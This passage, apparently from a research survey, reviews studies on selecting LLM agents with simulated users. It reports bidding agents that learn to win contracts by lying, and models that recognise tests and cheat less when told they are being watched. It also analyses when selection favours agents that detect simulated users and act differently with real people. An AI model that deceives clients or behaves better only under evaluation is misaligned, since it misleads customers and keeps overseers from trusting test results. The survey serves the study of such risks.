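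In one of the 50 scenarios, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder charges at least $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can meet both requirements, which the researchers intended as an incentive to lie. The client's instructions include checking whether a bidder promised to meet the requirements. The arena ends when the client chooses a bidder, so a bidder that promises 14 days never has to deliver.

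After a five-round session, one bidder reviews what happened and rewrites its own instructions. In the main experiment, it can change them in any way. The table shows results before and after this revision for some of the six models. "Allowed" means that the bidder's instructions permitted deception.

| Bidder | Win rate | Sessions with a false claim | False claims per session | Turns with a false claim |
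|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, allowed | 0.12 to 0.56 | 94% to 98% | 3.88 to 3.82 | 70% to 82% |
| Qwen, not mentioned | 0.08 to 0.44 | 88% to 94% | 3.62 to 3.74 | 52% to 68% |
| GPT-5, allowed | 0.08 to 0.46 | 98% to 96% | 3.58 to 3.84 | 78% to 86% |
| GPT-5, not mentioned | 0.06 to 0.48 | 94% to 98% | 3.46 to 3.92 | 64% to 78% |
| DeepSeek, not mentioned | 0.04 to 0.20 | 84% to 92% | 3.02 to 3.42 | 40% to 60% |

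Qwen's win rate rose from 0.12 to 0.56, while the share of its turns containing a false claim rose from 70% to 82%. Ying and colleagues conclude that the agents learned to win by lying better. They also describe the number of Qwen's false claims per session as rising, but it fell slightly.

Even when the instructions did not mention deception, at least 84% of single-turn sessions contained a false claim before any revision. The experiment can therefore show that revision spread deception over more of a bidder's turns, but not that revision caused it.

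The starting figures raise further doubts. They are identical to results from a separate test in which each bidder sends only one message. With one message per session, the share of turns containing a false claim should equal the share of sessions containing one, but Qwen's figures are 70% of turns and 94% of sessions. The client has to choose one of the two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 1. They do in the multi-turn debates, but in the single-message test Qwen's win rate was 0.12 in one position and 0.02 in the other, and the published tables don't show who won the rest.

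If the revised bidders competed in debates, part of the increase may come from the change of format. Without any revision, Qwen won 20% to 36% of its debates when deception was allowed. A rise from that range to 56% would still be substantial, but smaller than the published increase.

Ying and colleagues also steered the revision, using three models and ten scenarios in which deception was allowed. They told some agents that truth was a disadvantage in this market. They told others not to lie because getting caught would ruin their reputation, though the arena did not track reputation. With the advice to be honest, Gemini won every contract and Kimi kept a high win rate. The share of turns with a false claim fell to about 40%, but these two agents made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after unsteered revision. Ying and colleagues describe this increase as the greater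 rhetorical effort that honesty requires. However, they define the number as a count of false claims, so the advice concentrated the lies in fewer turns without making the bidders honest.

In nine new scenarios, Qwen won all its contracts when advised to deceive and 67% when advised to be honest. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that deception transfers better. But 67% is six of the nine scenarios, and the "honest" strategy may still have contained many lies.

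The human check is more convincing, since two experts who reviewed 50 sessions agreed with the simulated client's choice 96% of the time. People who see only the bids may therefore choose the same bidders as GPT-4o, including dishonest ones. When the agents assessed their own statements after unsteered revision, they identified all the deceptive ones, so simple confusion about the facts is unlikely to explain the deception.

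### Is the deception evolutionarily stable?

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy". The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced this term in 1973 for a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once almost everyone uses it. Write $E(X,Y)$ for the average payoff of strategy $X$ against strategy $Y$. Strategy $S$ is stable if, for every alternative $T$, either

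$$E(S,S) > E(T,S)$$

or the two payoffs are equal and $E(S,T) > E(T,T)$. The first condition matters most because a rare newcomer nearly always meets the established strategy. If the newcomer does equally well against that strategy, what counts is how the two do in the few encounters with the newcomer.

An invasion test checks whether a strategy $S$ is stable. Researchers fill a population with agents that use $S$, add a few that use an alternative $T$, and copy agents in proportion to their payoffs. $S$ is not stable if any alternative spreads, so they need to repeat the test with many alternatives.

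Bidding makes the test simpler because one side must win. If identical bidders swap positions, each wins half the time on average, so $E(S,S)$ is 0.5. An honest newcomer can spread among deceivers if it wins more than half its contracts against them. If it wins exactly half, it has no disadvantage, and deception still fails the definition.

In Ying and colleagues' experiment, one bidder revised its instructions once while its opponent stayed the same. This was not an invasion test, because there was no population and winning did not produce more copies. The researchers allowed only one revision in order to isolate its immediate effect. The design is reasonable for that purpose, but it cannot establish stability or show that deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations, as Boudry requires.

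Gemini's perfect win rate after the advice to be honest is the closest thing to a test of whether an honest bidder could invade. A strategy with fewer deceptive turns could evidently beat an opponent that had not revised its instructions. But that strategy still contained many false claims, so the result does not show that an honest bidder could succeed.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied how cooperation, rather than honesty, changes under selection over several generations. Their agents played a game in which one agent could give up resources and its partner would receive twice that amount. Agents could see how their partners had recently treated others. The half with the most resources survived each generation, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

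Cooperation increased over the generations in populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but declined in populations of GPT-4o. The rules were the same, so competition for survival did not by itself determine whether cooperation rose or fell. The language model wrote every new strategy, so it influenced which strategies selection could act on. Generous agents could also benefit from their record, whereas Ying and colleagues' client had no information about a bidder's past.

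### Penalising detected falsehoods

The auditor in the bidding arena could take part in selection. Suppose it examines each winning bid, detects a lie with probability $p$, and never accuses an honest bidder. A contract is worth 1 and a bidder caught lying pays a penalty $F$, so winning by deception is worth $1-pF$ on average. Let $h$ be the probability that an honest bidder beats a deceptive one.

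In a population of deceivers, each earns $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-pF)$ per contest, while a rare honest newcomer earns $h$. Honesty can therefore spread when

$$pF > 1 - 2h$$

In an honest population, each bidder earns one half, and a rare deceiver earns $(1-h)(1-pF)$. Honesty is then safe from deceivers when

$$pF > 1 - \frac{1}{2(1-h)}$$

If honest bidders win 20% of their contests with deceivers, these thresholds are 0.6 and 0.375. When a bidder caught lying loses only the contract ($F=1$), the auditor must catch more than 60% of lies for honesty to spread among deceivers, but only 37.5% to keep an honest population honest. If it catches 50%, whichever strategy is already common will persist. The language-model bidders were deceptive from the start, so developers would need the higher rate unless they began with honest variants. Tripling $F$ reduces the required rates to 20% and 12.5%.

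The auditor could see each bidder's true profile, which an ordinary client cannot. It agreed closely with human experts about which turns were deceptive (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86). The shop's developers could similarly check many claims against their database, which records whether a refund went through. But there may be no record to check a claim that a kettle is especially quiet, so the agent would risk little by inventing it.

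A penalty for detected lies also favours lies that are harder to detect. If two lies win equally often, variants that use the less detectable one leave more copies, so $p$ falls over the generations unless the checks improve. Filtering had a similar effect in Williams and colleagues' booking task.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, modelled how selection by an imperfect test can spread harmful traits. The simulation contains no language models. Each simulated model has a set of "beliefs", and every belief has two numbers, its effect on the test score and its true value to the world. Beliefs that raise the score but do harm count as deceptive. If both numbers follow a normal distribution with mean zero and have correlation $\rho$, the initial share of deceptive beliefs is

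$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$$

This gives 25% when the test is unrelated to true value and about 10% when the correlation between them is 0.8. Models with higher test scores have more descendants. Deceptive beliefs made up 35% on average after selection with an unrelated test and disappeared after selection with a perfect one.

Eicher then grouped the beliefs into beneficial, neutral and deceptive clusters. When 10% came from the deceptive cluster, deceptive beliefs made up 32% of the final population. The counting method may explain some of the difference, because the neutral cluster can also produce beliefs that raise the score but do slight harm.

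In a more complex version, Eicher tried several changes to the tests and compared each with a baseline.

| Change | Test score | True value | Share of deceptive beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests gradually track true value better | −0.101 | +0.048 | −0.044 |
| Tests adapt to target common deceptive beliefs | +0.010 | −0.060 | no clear change reported |
| Both, with mutation | −0.006 | +0.122 | −0.087 |

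Better tests reduced deception but also lowered scores, which Eicher considers economically damaging. But a lower score on a more accurate test may just mean that the models no longer get credit for harmful beliefs. The increase in true value from better tests alone was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Targeting common deceptive beliefs without better tests reduced true value.

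Only the combination of all three changes reduced deception and increased true value without a significant loss in score. Eicher did not test pairs of changes, such as better tests with mutation, so it is unclear whether all three were necessary. The simulated models also could not recognise a test and behave differently during it. Eicher suggests that later work could include models that try to maximise their test score while minimising their true value.

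## How simulated users differ from people, and whether agents can tell, 2025–2026

The simulated models in Eicher's experiment could not recognise a test. A language-model agent has more evidence because its partner writes whole messages, and any consistent difference between simulated users and people could reveal which one is writing. These differences also affect how well an agent's score in simulation predicts its performance with people.

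### The same tasks with people and with simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran all 165 tasks of τ-bench with people playing the customer. They recruited 451 adults through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Three different people did each task, and each read a customer's brief, chatted with the agent and filled in a survey. Then 31 language models played the same customers, with GPT-5.2 as the agent for both people and models.

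To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues built the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four of them concern behaviour: communication style, how much specific information the user gives, how the user handles uncertainty, and how the user reacts when something goes wrong. For each feature, such as the share of polite messages, a program compares the simulator's value $M$ with the human value $H$:

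$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

The score for communication style is the average similarity over several features, including politeness and message length. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, for a similarity of 48. Short messages made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, for a similarity of 7.

The fifth score compares the agent's success rate with the simulator to its success rate with people. The program sorts the tasks into five groups by difficulty, takes the difference between the two rates in each group, and subtracts the average difference from 100. The sixth score measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the conversations match people's.

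| User | Style | Information | Uncertainty | Reactions | Outcomes | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 80.8 | 61.6 | 46.9 |

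DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index, 76.0. The models in the last two rows, which were trained specifically to imitate people, did worse than the general-purpose ones.

Simulators differed most from people in style, being more polite and more uniform. They also tended to give more information at the start. A simulated customer might open with a full name, e-mail address, order number and date of purchase, where a real one just asks for help with a return. However, the main figure for this comes from UserLM-8B, which gave 4.8 identifying details per message, compared with 2.6 for people. General-purpose models were much closer to people in how much information they gave than in style.

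Simulators also objected less than people did. People used more accusatory language, while GPT-4o more often politely tried another approach (19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people). The program counted words and phrases in all messages, not only those that followed a mistake, so these figures do not measure how users react to a particular error.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". The agent did worse with all four specially trained simulators than with people. The researchers attribute this to the simulators' trouble following their briefs, so a lower success rate does not make a simulator more realistic.

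The index compares average behaviour, so it can miss a lack of variety among simulated users. If half of all customers were always polite and the other half never were, a simulator that was polite in every second message would get a perfect score for politeness.

Better instructions may not be enough to fix these problems. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings. Some features became more like people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the average error in success rates rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

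### Generous ratings and strict rewards

Simulated users also rate conversations, and a developer can use these ratings as fitness scores. On scales with three to five options, GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 1.11 points for how human-like the agent was and by 0.83 points for willingness to use it again. Its ratings of the agent's success at the task were 0.15 points lower than people's.

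If a simulator overrated every variant by the same amount, it would not change which variants are selected. But the ratings from Zhou and colleagues cover only one agent, so they cannot show whether a simulator would overrate some variants more than others.

The results of τ-bench's database check also often differ from people's judgement. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it marked as successes. This does not show which measure is right, because people may be happy with a refund that breaks the shop's rules, and the original test contains errors. But selecting agents only on the database check would mean selecting for something quite different from what customers consider a success.

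Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a safety test of influence campaigns. A version without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

### Errors that depend on the customer

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulation is equally accurate for different groups of people. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each participant did four of 18 selected τ-bench retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent.

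Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. If a developer changed simulators between rounds of selection, a gap of almost nine points could easily hide several rounds of progress or be mistaken for it.

The 18 tasks covered six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent never completed in five simulated runs to tasks it always completed. Averaged over the levels, the simulated success rate was 50% by design, and participants in the United States achieved 45.2%. These averages are close because larger errors at individual levels partly cancelled out. On tasks with a simulated success rate of zero, these participants succeeded 30.8% of the time, and on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%, they succeeded only 39.0% of the time.

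Some of this difference is probably an artefact of how Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks. They used the results of five simulated runs, then compared the results from people with those same runs. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it in all five runs. If the researchers had run the simulation again, its results on the hardest tasks would probably have improved too.

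That problem affects all groups alike, so it is unlikely to explain the differences between them. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34. The last column gives the average difference from the simulated success rate across difficulty levels.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Error of the simulation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
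| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| United States, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The agent's success rate did not differ by a statistically significant amount between countries, but it did between the two American dialects. Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 points, although that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. A shop that selected its agents in simulation could therefore fail to notice that a variant serves some customers badly.

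Conversations with simulated users and with people also failed for different reasons. The researchers examined 45 failures of each kind and found the agent mainly responsible for 48.9% of those with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people, who more often misunderstood the task or followed only part of their brief. Selecting agents in simulation therefore rewards them for carrying out requests correctly and gives them less practice helping customers who make mistakes.

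### Behaviours that simulators miss or invent

Customer service is only one kind of conversation. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 simulators with people who were using a chatbot for coding or writing. They also looked at the whole range of behaviour, which averages can miss. Their method has four steps:

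1. Take 5,000 real conversations for each kind of task, and have a language model extract the user's goal from each.
2. Give the same goals to a simulator and let it talk to an assistant.
3. Have a language model describe how each user behaved, for example how they made requests and how much background they gave.
4. Sort similar descriptions into 500 clusters, and measure how differently real and simulated users are spread over the clusters.

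The measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if both groups have identical distributions. The first row of the table compares real users with other real users who had similar goals.

| User | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8B | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |

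All the simulators were far from the human range, especially in writing. UserLM-8B came closest there, but its training data overlapped with the conversations in the test. HumanLM-opinion was among the best for coding, but its index in customer service was only 46.9. A simulator that is realistic for one task may therefore not be realistic for another.

Mehri and colleagues compared clusters of mostly real users with clusters of mostly simulated ones, with Gemini 3.1 Pro simulating users on coding tasks. The simulator missed terse messages, businesslike exchanges and blunt commands. It produced users who were too enthusiastic, thanked the assistant profusely and kept saying hello and goodbye. But it did capture users who rejected a solution, asked for an alternative or pointed out an error, so simulated users do not always object too little.

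*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by people with 1,856 by simulated users. The tasks involved planning trips, recipes or gifts, or learning a skill. People more often worked step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at once, except when choosing gifts. The comparison was not perfectly matched, because the people had a wider range of tasks and talked to several brands of assistant, while the simulated users talked only to GPT models.

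Many of the 24 simulators resembled one another, particularly those from the same developer, and averaging over simulators helps little when they share quirks. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation reduced the distance between simulated and real users from 0.246 to 0.226. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to a similar simulator, Gemma 4 31B, increased the distance from 0.297 to 0.346.

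### Separating simulated users from people

An agent could in principle use these differences to treat simulated users and people differently. Showing that training has produced such an agent takes evidence for four separate claims:

1. Statistical methods can separate simulated users' messages from people's.
2. A language model can say which kind of user it is dealing with.
3. The model behaves differently as a result.
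4. Training made that difference in behaviour larger.

There is strong evidence that simulated users can be statistically distinguished from real ones. Mehri and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each of their 24 simulators, using descriptions of real and simulated users. The classifiers were 90.9% to 99.6% accurate on conversations they had not seen. However, they had thousands of labelled examples and descriptions of complete conversations, which an agent in the middle of a conversation does not have.

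People can also often tell simulated users from human ones. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators compared two conversations by users with the same profile and picked the one they thought was human. They were right more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the simulated user, but only 49.5% of the time when the model had been trained for the role.

The type of conversation also matters. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared real and simulated users in coding sessions and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements. The 95% confidence interval (40.5% to 51.6%) includes 50%, so they may have been guessing. A program could still find differences that the annotators missed.

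### Language models that recognise tests

Some of the most direct evidence that a language model can recognise simulated users comes from *MIMESIS*, where a judge model had to distinguish conversations with people from conversations with simulators. The judge was 92% accurate when Claude Opus 5 played the user, compared with 50% by chance, even though Opus 5 received one of the highest ratings for a human-like writing style. With the simulator that was hardest to detect, the judge was still about 89% accurate.

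The cues that help tell simulated users from people probably go beyond wording. The instructions for a judge model in *ConvApparel* (2026) mention polished sentences, perfect memory of earlier messages and emotions that seem acted as signs of a simulated user. People abbreviate, forget details, wander off the subject and may leave abruptly. The developers expected these cues to be useful, but the list does not measure how well each one works.

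Removing one cue that a user is simulated can leave others in place. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that judge models could rate a simulator as realistic even when its vocabulary was unlike people's. The scores also changed with the judge, so a simulator that passes as human to one judge may not pass as human to an agent.

Most research on recognition is broader and tests whether a model can tell any kind of test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen transcript from real use, counting ties as half. Guessing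 gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best among each developer's models.

Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to Li and colleagues, the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The newer work found two weaknesses in that method. Questions that work well for one model can work badly for another, and judges are influenced by which model wrote the assistant's replies, which accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. For example, every judge rated conversations with Claude as more like real use.

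Smaller models also contain some information about whether they are being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The classifiers could distinguish tests from real use, and did so better in larger models.

These results are only indirect evidence about simulated users. Many of the tests are short exam-like questions, which a model can recognise as tests without knowing how people converse. The models also answered questions about finished transcripts, and may not consider whether a conversation is a test unless asked.

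Anthropic has tried to measure how realistic the simulated conversations from its auditing tool, Petri, seem. Petri has one language model create situations in which to test another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared these tests with real coding sessions and chose the more realistic one. It chose the test in 4.6% of comparisons, and in 32.8% after the auditing model received real instructions, tools and code. If the two were equally realistic, it would choose the test in 50%. However, *measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile* reports that judges favour whichever transcript they see second, so the figure depends heavily on which one is shown first.

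### Changes in behaviour during tests

Recognising a test affects selection only if it changes what a model does. According to Anthropic, many capable models do behave differently when they recognise one, and may act more cautiously than in real use.

Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes research in which models did more covert harm after researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less after researchers added it. This is better evidence that awareness affects behavior than a correlation would be, because situations that make a model suspicious may also change its behavior for other reasons.

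In a simpler experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one sentence to a programming task that offered an opportunity to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. This reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result tentative, and it comes from one sentence in one task. It also doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 can recognise a test on its own, because the model was told it was being tested.

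Developers also look for unprompted effects of test awareness. In Anthropic's automated tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge with information about the model's internal activity linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company does not report how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour or in which direction.

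There is evidence that agents behave differently with simulated customers than with people, but not of why. The agent in the study by Seshadri and colleagues used polite phrases in 52.0% of its messages to simulated users and 41.1% of its messages to people. It also omitted information or got it wrong in 31.4% of tasks with simulated users, compared with 12.2% to 23.6% of tasks with people, depending on the group. But an agent may answer a polite customer politely without recognising that the customer is simulated. To test whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers could keep the customer's messages the same and change only what the agent believes about who wrote them.

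### Whether training strengthens the difference

Training can make models mention tests more often. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. They also cite work in which, after reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve its abilities, OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being assessed. Hobbhahn gives a rate of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning.

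These figures measure how often models mention tests, not how much their behaviour changes. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 reacted to the added sentence to different degrees, but two releases differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show which part of the training was responsible.

None of these studies shows that training made an evolved conversational agent treat simulated users and people more differently than its ancestors did. The closest evidence comes from the agents that learned to target gameable users, but all the users in that experiment were simulated.

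A developer could test whether agents evolve to treat people and simulated users differently by giving the first and last generations the same tasks with both. Suppose the first generation pushes extra purchases in 10% of conversations with either group, while the last does so in 5% of conversations with simulated users and 25% of conversations with people. The difference has grown from zero to 20 percentage points. Evolving another population in which agents are removed at random would show how much of that growth came from mutation.

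### When selection favours detection

Whether selection would favour such agents depends on where their fitness comes from. Suppose a share $s$ of the conversations that count towards fitness are with simulated users and the rest are with people. One way of behaving earns $a$ more with simulated users, and another earns $b$ more with people. Compared with an agent that always chooses the wrong one, an agent that sticks to the first gains $sa$ and one that sticks to the second gains $(1-s)b$. An agent that always recognises its partner gains both. Its advantage over the better of the two fixed agents is therefore

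$$\min\bigl(sa,\ (1-s)b\bigr)$$

If all fitness comes from one kind of simulated user, $s$ is 1 and the advantage of recognising people is zero, because the agent never meets any. Selection does not act directly on how the agent would behave with people, but that behaviour can still change. The same prompt or weights produce its behaviour with both, so a habit that raises fitness with simulated users, such as demanding five facts at once, will often carry over to people as a correlated response.

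Telling partners apart also gives an agent no advantage when the same behaviour works best with all of them. Ofria's organisms did benefit from detecting the test, because they gained by copying themselves slowly there and quickly elsewhere.

Recognition also has to be accurate enough. An agent that identifies both kinds of partner with accuracy $r$, and always acts on its guess, does better than either fixed agent when

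$$r > \frac{\max\bigl(sa,\ (1-s)b\bigr)}{sa+(1-s)b}$$

If the online shop scores its variants on 900 simulated conversations and 100 real ones, with the same amount at stake in each, an agent benefits from trying to tell them apart only if it is right more than 90% of the time. If the right behaviour is worth nine times as much with a real customer, any accuracy better than guessing is enough. An agent that departs from its usual behaviour only when the cues are strong can benefit at a lower overall accuracy.

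Mehri and colleagues' classifiers exceeded 90% using whole conversations, but an agent choosing its first reply has only the customer's first message.

An agent that can tell simulated customers from real ones does not necessarily harm the real ones. If variants demand five facts from simulated customers but only an order number from real ones, real customers get good service, but the simulated scores no longer predict how the agent treats them. Detection is more dangerous when simulated conversations serve as a safety test and real ones reward behavior that would fail it. A developer who adds feedback from real customers to improve the fitness score may unintentionally create these conditions.

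Different simulators can also reward different behaviour, so an agent can benefit from detecting which one it is talking to, even if it never meets a person during selection. It might learn to be brief with one language model and apologetic with another. It could then treat real customers like whichever simulator their messages resembled.

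## Simulated users fitted to human behaviour, 2025–2026

An agent has less to exploit when its simulated users behave more like people. The two main ways to achieve this are to train a language model on messages that real users wrote, or to search for instructions that make an ordinary model reproduce human variety.

### Training a model to play the user

Most language models are trained to be helpful assistants, and they still behave somewhat like assistants when they play a user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model, UserLM, to predict the user's messages rather than the assistant's. They used 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT from the WildChat collection.

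For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the user wanted, without the details. UserLM reads this summary and the conversation so far, then writes the next user message or a marker that ends the conversation. The summary lets developers steer UserLM towards a task without giving it a full specification, which it would only repeat. UserLM matched real users' messages better when training started from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, than from a model already trained as an assistant.

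The table compares the version with eight billion weights with GPT-4o playing a user.

| Measure | Real users | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 94.0% | 74.4% | 94.6% |
| Words shared with the summary | 1.7% | 7.7% | 2.7% |
| "Human" score from a detector of AI text | 90.2% | 3.3% | 80.2% |
| Keeps to the user's role | – | 38.9% | 94.0% |
| Keeps to its own goal | – | 71.0% | 94.7% |

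The researchers tested whether a simulator kept to its role by having it ask the assistant a multiple-choice question. The assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the simulator for the answer. When GPT-4o played the user, it usually gave one, as an assistant would. The smaller GPT-4o mini did better than GPT-4o on the last two measures, so a stronger assistant is not necessarily a better simulated user.

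Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o help simulated users with 65 mathematics and programming tasks. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when it also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. They consider the lower score more realistic, but no human users did these tasks for comparison. UserLM-8B conveyed less of the required information and often added demands of its own, such as a name for the function, so some of the 17-point drop may come from the simulator's mistakes. In customer service, UserLM-8B had a lower User-Sim Index than general-purpose models.

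### The same agent trained with different users

Suh and colleagues asked whether a fitted simulator produces agents that people prefer. They trained copies of one small agent, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and changed only the simulator:

- A role-playing model invented the whole user side from a summary of the goal.
- A second version started with a real person's opening message and then role-played.
- A third also received a random persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.
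- The fitted simulator started with a real opening message too, but had learned to continue from 268,636 WildChat conversations.

All four ran on the same 14-billion-parameter model. Each agent trained by reinforcement learning in roughly 100,000 conversations of up to five exchanges. Two judge models scored each conversation for helpfulness. The judges could see the user's goal, but the agent could not.

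The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, each person saw replies from two anonymous agents side by side, chose one reply and continued from it. Ties counted as half a win.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first agent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
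| Trained with fitted simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fitted simulator, against role-playing | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-playing model raised the agent's score with that model from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, yet people liked the trained agent no better than the untrained one. This is some of the clearest evidence that the choice of simulator affects how well training carries over to people. Participants often described the agent trained with the fitted simulator as more personal and natural, though some found its replies too long when they wanted something brief.

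The human study compared the fitted simulator only with the first role-playing version, which also invented its opening messages, so some of the benefit could have come from using real openings. Suh and colleagues separated the two effects with WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations. Three other judge models checked each reply against a list of requirements. Agents trained with plain role-playing beat the untrained agent in 55.4% of comparisons. This rose to 59.9% with real openings, 61.3% with personas as well, and 68.4% with the fitted simulator. The gain from adding personas was too small to distinguish from chance. Real openings helped, but learning the later messages from people seems to have helped more.

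WildBench and the fitted simulator's training data both come from WildChat, so the benchmark may favour the fitted simulator. WildBench also tests only one reply to a fixed conversation. The human study had neither limitation, but it covered only writing. On WildBench, the fitted simulator's advantage over plain role-playing was largest in creative writing, where 12.9 percentage points more requirements were met, and there was no clear difference in mathematics or programming. People's preference in the human study may therefore be smaller for other kinds of work.

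### Larger simulators and unfamiliar ones

A stronger role-playing model did not produce a clearly better agent. When Suh and colleagues replaced the persona simulator's model with newer ones of 14 and 32 billion weights, the agents' win rates over the untrained agent were 60.0% and 63.3%, compared with 61.3% for the original model. With fitted simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, the rates were 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%, so only the largest brought a clear gain. Larger fitted simulators also predicted real users' messages better, so the agent probably trained with more realistic replies.

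In cross-simulator tests, judge models scored every agent with every simulator. The table shows two of the test simulators.

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained agent | Trained with role-playing | Role-playing, real openings and personas | Trained with fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fitted | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |

Tests with the role-playing simulator showed almost no difference between the trained agents. Tests with the fitted simulator showed clear differences and correctly ranked the agents that people had compared. When tested with the fitted simulator, an agent trained on role-playing with real openings fell further behind at each turn of the conversation.

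But the cross-simulator test exaggerated the improvement. Plain role-playing raised the judges' score for the agent with the unfamiliar fitted simulator by 12 points, while people noticed no improvement. The judges may have rewarded qualities that people did not value in their writing, or the fitted simulator may still have been too unlike real people.

All the agents were small, with at most three billion weights, and the conversations were short and in English. A fitted simulator may also become less realistic as the agent changes, because the conversations become less like those the simulator was trained on. The agent could then exploit the simulator's mistakes. Suh and colleagues suggest starting at various points in real conversations and simulating only a few turns, although this would give an agent less practice with questions that help later in the conversation. The online shop would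 pose another problem, because its simulated customers must follow detailed briefs and WildChat provides little practice at that.

### Earlier agents that people tested

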